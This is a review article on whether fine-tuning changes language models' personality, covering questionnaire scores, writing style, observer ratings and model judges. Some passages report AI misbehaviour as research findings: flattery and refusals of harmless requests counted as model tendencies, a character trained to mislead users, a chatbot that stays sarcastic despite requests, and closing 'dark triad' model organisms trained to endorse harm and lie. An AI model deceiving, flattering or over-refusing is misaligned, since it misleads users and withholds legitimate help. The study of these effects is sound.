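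Matching all five traits is also a strict standard. A model that got each trait right 62% of the time, with independent errors, would match only about three profiles in 32, and one that was right 80% of the time would match about ten. Rajput and colleagues argue that because personality is a profile of five traits, success on single traits overstates what training has achieved. This is a good argument if the goal is to simulate a particular person, but a developer who only wants an agreeable chatbot has less reason to care whether its openness is right.

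The essays may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues had tried to train their classifier on essays from the same collection, and it could tell high from low trait levels only 50% to 60% of the time. If a classifier can barely detect the traits in the essays, a model trained to imitate them will probably not pick up much personality either. Rajput and colleagues also blame the unguided essays and recommend text in which people respond to specific situations.

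### A steadier trait or a steadier habit?

The one clear effect Rajput and colleagues found was that fine-tuning reduced the spread of the models' questionnaire answers by roughly 15% to 33%, under three ways of wording the answer options. With numbered options, for example, GPT-3.5's spread fell from 1.80 to 1.23. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning makes the models' answers more reliable.

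A smaller spread is not always an improvement. Rajput and colleagues say that they calculated the spread over the 32 profiles. If they pooled answers given under different profiles, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have a very large spread. On the scale from 1 ("Very much like me") to 5 ("Not like me at all"), it would answer 1 to "Accept people as they are" under the 16 agreeable profiles and 5 under the 16 disagreeable ones. A fall in spread would then mean that the model was responding less to the profile. If they instead measured the spread within each profile, a fall could mean that the answers had become more consistent with one another. A model that drifted toward answering 3 to everything would have a low spread on either calculation. It would also match very few profiles, which is what happened.

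Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared the answers that 56 models, none tuned for a trait, gave to ordinary and reverse-scored items. This comparison can help distinguish a trait from a habit of answering. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", so across people the two kinds of answer should move in opposite directions. Among nearly 21,000 people they did, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. A model that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the other, whatever the items were about. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models to this kind of response bias, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences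 between people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, so their answers were perfectly consistent but gave no information about personality.

The same method separates trait from response bias in a single model. The trait, measured as a distance from the midpoint, is half the difference between the model's average answers to ordinary and reverse-scored items. The bias is half the sum of the two averages, minus the midpoint of 3. A model that averages 5 on the ordinary agreeableness items and 1 on the reversed ones has a trait of +2, the maximum, and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait of 0 and a bias of +1. Li and colleagues' scores near 5.0 and 1.0 are therefore real shifts in the content of the answers, since no model could reach them by agreeing or disagreeing with everything. Rajput and colleagues' drop in spread could reflect a change in either trait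 or bias.

Other kinds of fine-tuning also make answers more uniform. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models to predict how individuals from 12 countries had answered a survey of values. The most accurate model, which had 70 billion weights, went from 50% to 58% correct, but the spread of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the spread among real people. For Nigerians, the spread was only 11% of the real one. Making the model's word choices more random did not restore the spread. These models were not trained on a personality trait, so the result is only a parallel, but it shows that training can improve answers on average by pulling them toward the most common one.

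### What a shift in scores can establish

If a fine-tuned model's answers shifted on a questionnaire with enough reverse-scored items, and the model had no personality prompt, that would show that the training had changed how the model describes itself. A control model fine-tuned on neutral data would strengthen the evidence, because fine-tuning on almost any text might move the answers a little. Neither BIG5-CHAT nor the essay study meets this standard.

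Even if trait fine-tuning clearly shifts a model's questionnaire answers, the model may have partly learned to recognize what each item measures. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The training strengthened the link between the value an item was meant to measure and the model's answer, but the effect was smaller in all four models when the researchers reworded the items to disguise the value. With only four models, this evidence is suggestive at best. If trait fine-tuning works the same way, a model could become much better at recognizing an agreeable answer without conceding more when it negotiates the price of a car.

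Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior without a matching shift in its questionnaire answers. Cho and colleagues compared their own system with two others that learned from the same dialogues through small trained modules added to a frozen model. On questionnaires that none of the systems had trained on, these two missed their target scores by 27 to 40 points out of 100. Answering with the midpoint every time would miss by about 29. Yet AI judges who read conversations between two agents built this way picked out the one with more of the trait 63% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cho and colleagues' system missed by only 9 to 12 points, largely because they had also trained it to give the right questionnaire answers. A developer who used only the questionnaire would have rejected both of the other systems, although one of them showed the trait in conversation at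 least as well as Cho and colleagues' system on two of the three models tested.

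## Do fine-tuned models write differently?

Fine-tuned models usually write differently, and both people and programs can often recognize the trained personality in their text. It is less clear whether they write differently from a model that is instructed to show the trait. Studies of very similar models have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

### Scoring a trait in text

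Researchers mainly score a trait in text by training a classifier on writing from people with known personality scores, counting words from prepared lists, or asking another language model to judge. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) used all three methods on conversations by AI agents, and only the judge took their context into account.

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the writers in its training data, which is often what they write about. *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) added small modules to existing models and trained them on social media and blog posts, so that a model writes like someone with given trait scores. One output for high extraversion is "the night is young and the party is just beginning", while one for low extraversion is about repairing a computer. Two personality psychologists read sets of five messages and judged whether each set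 came from a low, neutral or high setting. They were right 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 91% when the messages began with "I like to", which leads the model to name hobbies. The psychologists were probably recognizing topics as much as manner, so a chatbot that mostly answers questions about computer repair might be judged introverted because of its topic.

Mood words cause similar confusion. One low-agreeableness example is "i hate when people talk to you like you're a baby". An example for low life satisfaction, which is not a Big Five trait, is "i hate when people talk to me with their mouth full". A method that relies mainly on the word "hate" can't distinguish the two.

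The most widely used lists for counting words by category come from a program called LIWC. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2022) pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people. On average, LIWC's categories explained 5.1% of the differences in how people rated their own personalities and 38.5% of the differences in how observers rated them. So if a tuned model's word counts shift toward agreeableness, the safest conclusion is that readers will find it more agreeable.

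A model judge can follow a whole conversation and needs no training data. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) had its judge answer 0 or 1 for whether a trait was present in a text. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes judges' numerical scores as unreliable at fine resolution and uses a judge only to sort text into three groups. Even then, the judge's precision against human labels was 0.79 and its recall 0.82. Agreement with people also depends on the trait. In Contreras's study, the correlation for single replies ranged from 0.14 to 0.60.

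### An early attempt with GPT-2

Text length can also distort a trait score. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) scored texts with a model trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. They compared how well each text supported "This response is characterized by agreeableness" and the same sentence with the opposite trait. When they scored long documents whole, most came out close to 3, the middle of the scale, because a long document mixes conflicting signals with plain facts. GPT-2's scores also changed when the researchers rated only the first sentence of each reply.

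Karra and colleagues then fine-tuned five copies of GPT-2, one for each trait. They trained each copy on answers people had written to described situations in a competition, keeping only answers that scored above 4 out of 5 on the trait. To test a copy, they gave it statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I am full of ideas", and scored what it wrote next.

The target trait rose in four of the five copies. Extraversion rose from 3.07 to 3.39 and openness from 2.97 to 3.47, while conscientiousness and emotional stability each rose by only 0.08. In the copy trained on agreeable answers, agreeableness fell from 3.41 to 3.33 and openness rose by 0.45. The copy trained for openness gained more extraversion (0.56) than openness (0.50).

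Openness rose by at least 0.30 in all five copies. The most likely cause is something all the training answers shared, such as being thoughtful replies to a hypothetical problem, rather than the trait the researchers filtered for. A sixth copy trained on unfiltered answers would have shown how much of each change came from the type of answer. The test also mixed writing with self-description, because a model that continues "I am full of ideas" is already describing itself.

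### Training a character from a written description

Companies that sell chatbots also shape their models' characters, but they don't publish the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) toward each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, over-apologetic, flattering and loving ones. These characters are not Big Five traits, though the loving one is close to high agreeableness.

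The researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. One for the loving character begins "My conversational tone is calm, patient, and supportive". They gave the statements to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. They then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. Unlike those in BIG5-CHAT, the training examples didn't describe the character, so the small model had to learn to show it without being told to.

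In the last stage, each tuned model wrote 10,000 replies to requests about itself, such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it further on this text. This sometimes changed what a model wrote about as well as its tone. For example, the original Llama model wrote a haiku about snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after the first round of training, but after the second it wrote "My thoughts are popcorn".

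Maiya and colleagues avoided questionnaires because earlier studies, including the one by Han and colleagues, had found that models' self-reports match people's impressions of them only weakly. Questionnaires would also be a poor test of their method, because a model that has just trained on thousands of descriptions of its character would probably give matching answers whether or not it behaved that way.

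The researchers measured which traits a model chose to express. They offered it two words from a list of 144, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then replied to a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air guessed the chosen trait from the reply. From 25,000 such judgments the researchers calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rise more after a win against a highly rated rival. After training, the desired traits rose and opposing ones fell, even though the written statements described only the desired behavior. The three models' trait rankings also became more alike, with an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training toward the loving character.

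This test is clearly better than asking a model to rate itself, but trait words still appear in the instructions, and in one version the model picks the word that "feels most like you". That is quite close to a questionnaire item, except that the model has to express its choice in its writing. GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the model replies for training and judged the results, so it may have been detecting its own portrayal of a loving assistant. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using model judges may be circular and recommend adding human raters.

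They also tested whether models kept their character when told to drop it. Each model answered 500 prompts with one of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters each reply came from. Models that had the character only in their instructions often fell back into a generic assistant's voice. On average, the classifier recognized the characters of fine-tuned models most accurately.

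In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the tuned model then answered "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the stage in which models wrote about themselves, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

These results are good evidence that training changed the models' default way of writing. The classifier's task was fairly easy, though, because rhymes and constant apologies are easier to spot than a moderate rise in agreeableness. Persistence can also be a flaw. One of the eight instructions asked for a neutral, natural tone, and a chatbot that stays sarcastic after a customer asks for that is ignoring a reasonable request.

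### A study in which tuning made things worse

In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Tim Krabbe and Xiaodan Shi found no benefit from fine-tuning. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types along four either-or dimensions, such as extraversion or introversion. Psychologists often prefer the Big Five, but the MBTI's two-way labels are easier to score.

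Krabbe and Shi trained Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B on about 582,000 examples. Most were forum posts by people who had stated their type, and about 13% were everyday dialogues labeled by a classifier trained on those posts. They made two tuned versions of each model, one with a smaller LoRA adapter and one with a larger adapter. Every version, tuned or not, wrote 225 dialogues between two speakers with assigned types. The speakers were two colleagues discussing who should lead the next meeting, two people organizing medical supplies after a disaster, or two neighbors arguing over a mask rule in a supermarket. Three other models then judged each speaker's type.

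The table gives the judges' accuracy on each dimension, with their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) in brackets. Alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Model | Extraversion or introversion | Sensing or intuition | Thinking or feeling | Judging or perceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, untuned | 60% (0.44) | 62% (0.16) | 82% (0.62) | 76% (0.65) |
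| Ministral, smaller adapter | 46% (0.45) | 50% (0.09) | 74% (0.45) | 63% (0.38) |
| Ministral, larger adapter | 45% (0.43) | 52% (0.08) | 73% (0.49) | 69% (0.48) |
| Qwen, untuned | 53% (0.43) | 60% (0.02) | 79% (0.69) | 73% (0.58) |
| Qwen, smaller adapter | 46% (0.56) | 53% (0.05) | 78% (0.54) | 67% (0.46) |
| Qwen, larger adapter | 43% (0.41) | 55% (0.03) | 76% (0.52) | 67% (0.39) |

The tuned models were less accurate than the untuned ones in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. On extraversion, all four tuned models scored below the 50% expected from chance.

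The judges' agreement never reached 0.8, the usual standard for firm conclusions, and only one of the 24 figures passed 0.667, the minimum for tentative ones. For example, one speaker remarks that six months ago they wouldn't have believed that everyone would have to wear masks. Two judges read this as abstract thinking, a sign of intuition, while the third read it as attention to present circumstances, a sign of sensing.

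When judges rarely agree, a study can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose training raised the share of speakers who showed their assigned type from 70% to 80%, and the judges were wrong at random 30% of the time. Measured accuracy would rise only from 58% to 62%. The study's finding of no improvement is therefore weak evidence that tuning can't help, especially on sensing and intuition, where the judges hardly agreed.

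However, random errors would not normally turn an improvement into a consistent decline, but a bias could if the judges misread the tuned models' style. The judges agreed less about the tuned dialogues on the last two dimensions, possibly because the writing gave mixed signals. For example, one speaker scolds the other for making excuses and then signs off with "Love you lots!", as people do on social media. The decline is most believable for Ministral on thinking and feeling, where the judges were most accurate and the tuned versions lost 8 or 9 points.

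### Why the results conflict

Model size can't explain why Krabbe and Shi's results differ from those of Maiya and colleagues. Both studies tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, and no model in either had more than about 8 billion weights. Size may still limit how much training can add. *PersonaArena* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score on a test of staying in character rose from 3.66 to 3.88 after SFT and to 4.09 after DPO. GPT-4.1 scored 4.28 without this training.

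The training data is a better explanation. Krabbe and Shi point out that social media posts are very different from the dialogues they wanted. *AdaMARP* (2026), a study of role-playing, used the same Qwen model and found that training on existing role-play collections generally made it worse, while training on the study's own data made it better. But a Llama model trained on the study's data did slightly worse than one trained on an older collection.

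The training method probably also matters. Krabbe and Shi trained their models only to predict the next word of the examples. Maiya and colleagues' DPO stage used the small model's own replies as the rejected ones, so training pushed the model directly away from its usual voice. DPO also did better than SFT in PersonaArena and in the BIG5-CHAT writing test.

Krabbe and Shi also compared their tuned models with untuned models that had the assigned type in their instructions, so tuning had to improve on prompting. Cho and colleagues also gave their dialogue test to 59 human raters, who picked the right agent 73% of the time for a prompted Llama model and 70% to 79% of the time for three trained systems. The raters found the prompted dialogues the most natural, scoring them 74 out of 100, compared with 54 to 68 for the trained systems. As with questionnaire scores, training added little beyond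 what a good prompt achieved.

Krabbe and Shi's untuned models had plenty of room to improve on extraversion, yet tuning lowered their scores, most likely because the data was poorly matched. The evidence for a lasting change in writing comes mainly from Maiya and colleagues, who tested whether the character remained when the instructions no longer asked for it. Fine-tuning may therefore be most useful to developers who expect users to try to talk the chatbot out of its character.

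### Does a change of style count as a change of behavior?

A change in how a model writes is a change in behavior in the same narrow sense as a change in its questionnaire answers, but it can matter far more to users. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they are lonely may care mostly about its tone.

Fine-tuning can change a model's tone without changing the substance of its answer. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model in Maiya and colleagues' study and its sarcastic and poetic versions all refuse. The original replies "I can't help with that," the sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. The researchers describe this as changing manner rather than content.

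Some of their examples don't fit that description. In one, a user asks whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbor's barking dog. The original model covers noise rules, animal control and keeping a record of the barking. The nonchalant version suggests a chat through the fence, or enjoying the "free alarm system". Training toward a character that misleads users had a larger effect. It lowered Llama's score on a set of school science questions from 59% to 42%, probably because many of the training examples for that character contained subtly wrong answers.

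One way to separate the two kinds of change is to rewrite both replies in the same plain tone and see what difference remains. The steroid replies would be nearly identical, but the barking-dog replies would still give different advice. The same check works for the used car. If the tuned model thanks the seller for being patient and then names the same top price as before, its tone has changed but the customer pays the same amount for the car.

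## Do outside observers agree with what models say about themselves?

Outside observers agree only weakly with language models' self-reports. The two most detailed comparisons used prompted models and ordinary commercial models, so neither shows directly what happens after trait fine-tuning. Observers' ratings agree only modestly with self-reports even in people.

### What other people know about a person

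Some psychologists also have a person's friends, relatives or coworkers answer the inventory about that person. One reason is that strong motives distort how people see themselves, and not always in a flattering direction, as the psychologist Simine Vazire explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she recalls that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality. Their friends and family gave generous ratings, but still rated the smartest people as smarter than the rest.

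Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, turned this into the self-other knowledge asymmetry model. It predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, because people can keep their worries private. Others should be more accurate on traits that people strongly want or don't want to have, such as intellect. To test the model, Vazire collected ratings of 165 people from the people themselves, their friends and strangers. According to Luan et al. (2019), self-ratings predicted anxiety and similar outcomes better than others' ratings did, and the two predicted talkativeness and other signs of extraversion equally well.

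Vazire did not test agreeableness directly, but people also want to have that trait. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples covering about 44,000 people and found that others' ratings predicted school and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. However, Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, found that people close to someone predicted that person's daily behavior as accurately as the person did.

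People's self-ratings usually correlate with others' ratings of them at about 0.3 to 0.5. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, report correlations of 0.20 to 0.38 between people's self-ratings and their Facebook friends' ratings, averaging 0.30. Only 68 people had ratings from friends, and the friends answered ten questions. Longer questionnaires give somewhat higher figures. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* reports averages from 0.32 in a German sample to 0.47 in an Estonian one. *The Prospective Predictive Power of Parent-Reported Personality Traits and Facets* reports correlations between adolescent girls' self-ratings and their parents' ratings of 0.63 for extraversion and 0.38 for agreeableness.

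A model's self-ratings therefore don't need to match observers' ratings perfectly to do as well as a person's. But the main reason to trust people's self-ratings is that people know things about themselves that nobody else can see, and it is unclear whether a model's questionnaire answers draw on anything comparable. People's self-ratings are also relatively weak on agreeableness, a trait developers often want in a chatbot.

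### Observers who talk to the model

Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, adapted the method of asking friends and relatives to rate someone's personality. They prompted 100 copies of GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, to take on a name, an age and a personality described with adjectives such as "timid" and "silent". For each of these subjects, 15 more copies of GPT-4o played five friends, five relatives and five people from work. Each of these observers had five conversations with the subject, about situations such as an overgrown lawn or a tight project budget, and then rated it on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The subject answered the same items about itself.

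The subjects' self-ratings correlated with their assigned personalities at 0.93 to 0.97, which is unsurprising because the adjectives were still in the prompt when the subjects answered. The observers hadn't seen the adjectives, and their average ratings correlated with the assigned personalities at 0.84 to 0.86 for four traits and 0.55 for openness.

To find out which ratings better described the conversations, Huang and Hadfi recruited 16 people, who each read five dialogues and rated the subject on the same questionnaire. The table compares the GPT-4o ratings with theirs. The gap is the average distance from the human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, so a smaller gap means closer agreement. The rank correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of the subjects.

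| Trait | Gap, self-report | Gap, observers | Rank correlation, self-report | Rank correlation, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.28 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 1.19 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 1.07 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The observers' ratings were closer than the self-reports to the human ratings on every trait, including when Huang and Hadfi repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. The rank correlations are more mixed. Self-reports did slightly better on conscientiousness and extraversion for GPT-4o, and clearly better on extraversion for Llama-3 (0.78 against 0.60). For Qwen2.5, the observers did better on all five traits.

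The two measures can disagree because a rater can get a small gap by staying near the middle of the scale. Suppose people rate two subjects 2.5 and 3.5 for agreeableness, and the subjects rate themselves 1 and 5. The self-ratings put the subjects in the right order but miss by 1.5 points each. An observer who gave both subjects a 3 would miss by only 0.5 points each but wouldn't tell them apart. The evidence for observers over self-ratings is therefore strongest for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, where observers did better on both measures with all three models.

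Huang and Hadfi prompted one subject, Ethan, to have the lowest possible level of agreeableness, and he rated himself 1.7. But when his mentor asked for advice about a project, he suggested sharing resources evenly and apologized for not being more help. His observers gave him an average of 3.0, which seems fair. Across all the subjects, observers rated agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the subjects rated themselves. Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training, which teaches models to behave as users prefer, biased the self-ratings. Or the training may have kept subjects such as Ethan from being as unpleasant as their prompts required.

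With only 16 human raters, these correlations are very uncertain. If each person rated a different subject, an observed correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. The experiment also can't show how a fine-tuned model would rate itself without a personality in its prompt, because that model would have no adjectives to copy. Its self-ratings might be less extreme and less closely tied to the personality its developers wanted.

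### A questionnaire written for models

Self-reports might also fail because the Big Five describe differences between people, and models may differ from one another in other ways. Contreras tested this with 25 models, none tuned for a trait. He listed 12 tendencies that researchers had already seen vary between models, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests, and wrote 240 statements about them. For example, a model might rate whether it gives more background than the user asked for. Each model rated every statement 30 times.

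Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups statements that the models tended to answer alike. This left 100 statements in five groups. Responsiveness means adapting to the user, and deference means keeping to the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness is caution, especially about ambiguous requests. Boldness is being original and opinionated, and verbosity is adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help. The scores were very stable, since scores from half of the 30 rounds correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the other half.

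Contreras compared these scores with the ratings of everyday replies described earlier. The 151 human raters made 906 ratings, with a median of 37 per model. The model judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none rated models from its own company. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last column estimates how reliable the human ratings were, where 1 would mean that a second set of ratings would rank the models identically.

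| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

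People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were only weakly related to either set of judgments. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), well below the 0.30 that Peters and Matz found between people's self-reports and their Facebook friends' ratings. However, the friends knew the people they rated, whereas Contreras's raters were strangers reading single replies. Connelly and Ones found that strangers who had only a person's writing agreed with one another less than strangers who had any other kind of information. A fair human comparison would therefore probably be lower than 0.30.

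Models and human raters disagree most clearly about guardedness, the trait on which the raters were most consistent. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. Contreras suggests that training places a high value on caution, so models describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. This would fit Vazire's point about desirable traits, but it doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 describes itself as unusually unguarded.

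The requests may explain part of the failure. Connelly and Ones point out that observers can judge a trait only if the situation gives the person a chance to show it, and a request for restaurant recommendations gives a model few chances to be cautious. On the four requests that Contreras matched to guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose to 0.35. That figure comes from a few ratings for each model, and its interval includes zero.

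Verbosity was the only factor on which self-reports and human ratings agreed. Their correlation was 0.40, which is a good result because the human ratings were so unreliable that even a perfect self-report would have correlated with them at only about 0.56. But the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity was only weakly correlated with word count (0.12), and more strongly with the number of unrequested offers of help (0.35). A model that describes itself as wordy may therefore be reporting a habit of adding things the user didn't ask for, which readers notice even when the reply is short.

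### Why model judges can agree with self-reports and not with people

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, even though the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. This can happen if the judges' ratings overlap with the self-reports for one reason and with people's ratings for another. Suppose a judge gives a reply credit both for solving the user's problem and for sounding like an ideal assistant. People may agree with the judge because they also notice whether the problem was solved. A model's self-report may match the judge's rating because both models learned a similar idea of what a good assistant sounds like. The self-reports and people's ratings would then have little in common.

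Contreras tested a simpler explanation, that a single quality produced all three correlations. If so, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two, about 0.31. The observed correlation was 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. An earlier version of the analysis made the case look stronger because Contreras had failed to reverse some of the scores.

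Noise in the human ratings also widens the difference. After Contreras corrected for it, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.26, still only half of the judges' figure. Controlling for the length and formatting of the replies raised the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings to 0.67, so their agreement comes from something subtler than a shared preference for long replies with bullet points.

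The judges did rely on length when rating verbosity. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A reply can be long because the question was hard, and people seem to allow for this better than the judges do.

Model judges do much better when they rate people. Peters and Matz asked GPT-4 to rate 1,000 Facebook users from their posts, and its ratings correlated at 0.31 with the users' self-ratings. For the 68 users whose friends had also rated them, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the friends' ratings, about as closely as the users' self-ratings did. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model that talked with each person did better still, correlating at 0.38 to 0.58 with their questionnaire scores. The people being rated had not been through the same kind of training as the judges.

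Developers usually ask one model to rate another, which is a problem when the two models' training overlaps. If a developer trains a chatbot to be warm and attentive, its questionnaire answers and the judge's ratings may agree because both reflect the same idea of a warm assistant, even if customers find the chatbot tiresome. The risk is greater if the judge also wrote the training examples, as in the study by Maiya and colleagues. Contreras concludes that developers should check model judges against human ratings.

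### Do users notice a trained personality?

Raters in these studies were looking for particular traits, but chatbot users usually aren't. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what users notice. Its 90 participants each recalled five moments from the past week and rated messages encouraging them to exercise at those moments. GPT-4o wrote the messages by four methods, one of which used a version fine-tuned on other people's feedback about similar messages. Each method had a variant that used the recipient's Big Five scores.

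The fine-tuned version did no better than a simple prompt, and people did not rate messages that took their personality into account differently from other messages. People who happened to receive a larger share of these messages rated the messages they received as more personal and professional overall. But the share varied only between 40% and 57%, and differences between the people could explain part of the pattern.

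The study that matched messages to the recipient's personality gives only indirect evidence about trait fine-tuning, because the researchers did not give the model a personality of its own. They also asked how suitable the messages were, not what personality they conveyed. Someone may recognize that a message is unusually cheerful without finding it more useful. In the study by Cho and colleagues, human raters could identify which agent had more of a trait at a rate well above chance, but they had been asked to look for it.

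### What a rating shows, and how many it takes

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model judge's scores as estimates of the personality readers perceive in a text, not as measurements of a true trait. Human ratings are best read the same way. If a company wants customers to find its chatbot kind, it cares about their impression, and ratings measure that far better than a questionnaire does.

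An impression that a model is kind is weaker evidence of how it will act in a different situation than in the one observed, since a model can sound warm while holding firm on price. Other people's ratings of a person predict job performance partly because coworkers have watched that person work. Raters judging how a model haggles should therefore read its negotiations, including the final prices.

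One rater is rarely enough. Connelly and Ones found that two people who rate the same person correlate at only 0.43 for extraversion and 0.32 for agreeableness. Averaging helps, and the standard formula for the reliability of k raters, where r is the correlation between two of them, is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.32 between raters, five raters reach a reliability of 0.70 and nine reach 0.81. For extraversion, six are enough to pass 0.80. Huang and Hadfi similarly found that ratings improved little beyond five to seven observers, except for openness, where extra observers barely helped at all.

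Comparing models from single replies takes many more ratings, because each reply gives a rater little to go on. With a median of 37 human ratings per model, Contreras found reliabilities from 0.31 to 0.62. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and about 330 for deference or verbosity. These ratings should cover many different replies. One rating each of a hundred replies gives a better measure of a model than ten ratings each of ten replies, which may reflect the quirks of a few requests.

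A developer who only wants to know whether fine-tuning changed the impression a model makes often needs fewer. If each rating is of a different reply, about 16 ratings each of the tuned and untuned copies give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between them. Detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63 ratings of each. The number needed therefore depends on how large a change the training is likely to cause.

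These calculations assume that raters make independent mistakes, which cancel out when averaged, but model judges may make the same mistakes. Krabbe and Shi's three judges often disagreed, so averaging more of them might have helped. But if all judges give higher verbosity ratings to longer replies, adding more judges will make the average steadier but no more accurate. Even a small set of human ratings of the same replies can reveal this error, if the raters don't know which model wrote each reply.

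## Do fine-tuned models choose differently in cooperation games and moral dilemmas?

Fine-tuning toward a personality can change what a model chooses, but most of the direct evidence comes from one study. It trained models on the questionnaire answers of a callous and manipulative person, and the models then endorsed more harm and told more lies in short written scenarios. For the Big Five, the evidence comes from prompted rather than fine-tuned models. Their choices often shift in the same direction as people's, but much further.

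### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide a sum. In the trust game, the first player sends money to the second, who may return some of it. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a split and the second can refuse it, which leaves both with little or nothing.

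### Training on questionnaire answers alone

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models toward three traits that psychologists call the dark triad. Narcissism involves grandiosity, psychopathy a lack of feeling for others, and Machiavellianism strategic manipulation. People with these traits tend to score low on agreeableness and honesty-humility.

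Lulla and colleagues trained the models only on questionnaire statements and answers. They used 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, but left out 20 of the psychopathy statements when training OpenAI's models because those statements broke OpenAI's usage rules. Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement and gave "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" as the answer, whichever meant more of the trait. They altered some statements so that half the answers were agreement and half disagreement.

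A fourth training set of about 140 items combined all three traits. Four "light" sets used the same items with every answer reversed. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models (four from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Meta) on each of these eight sets, producing 56 tuned models.

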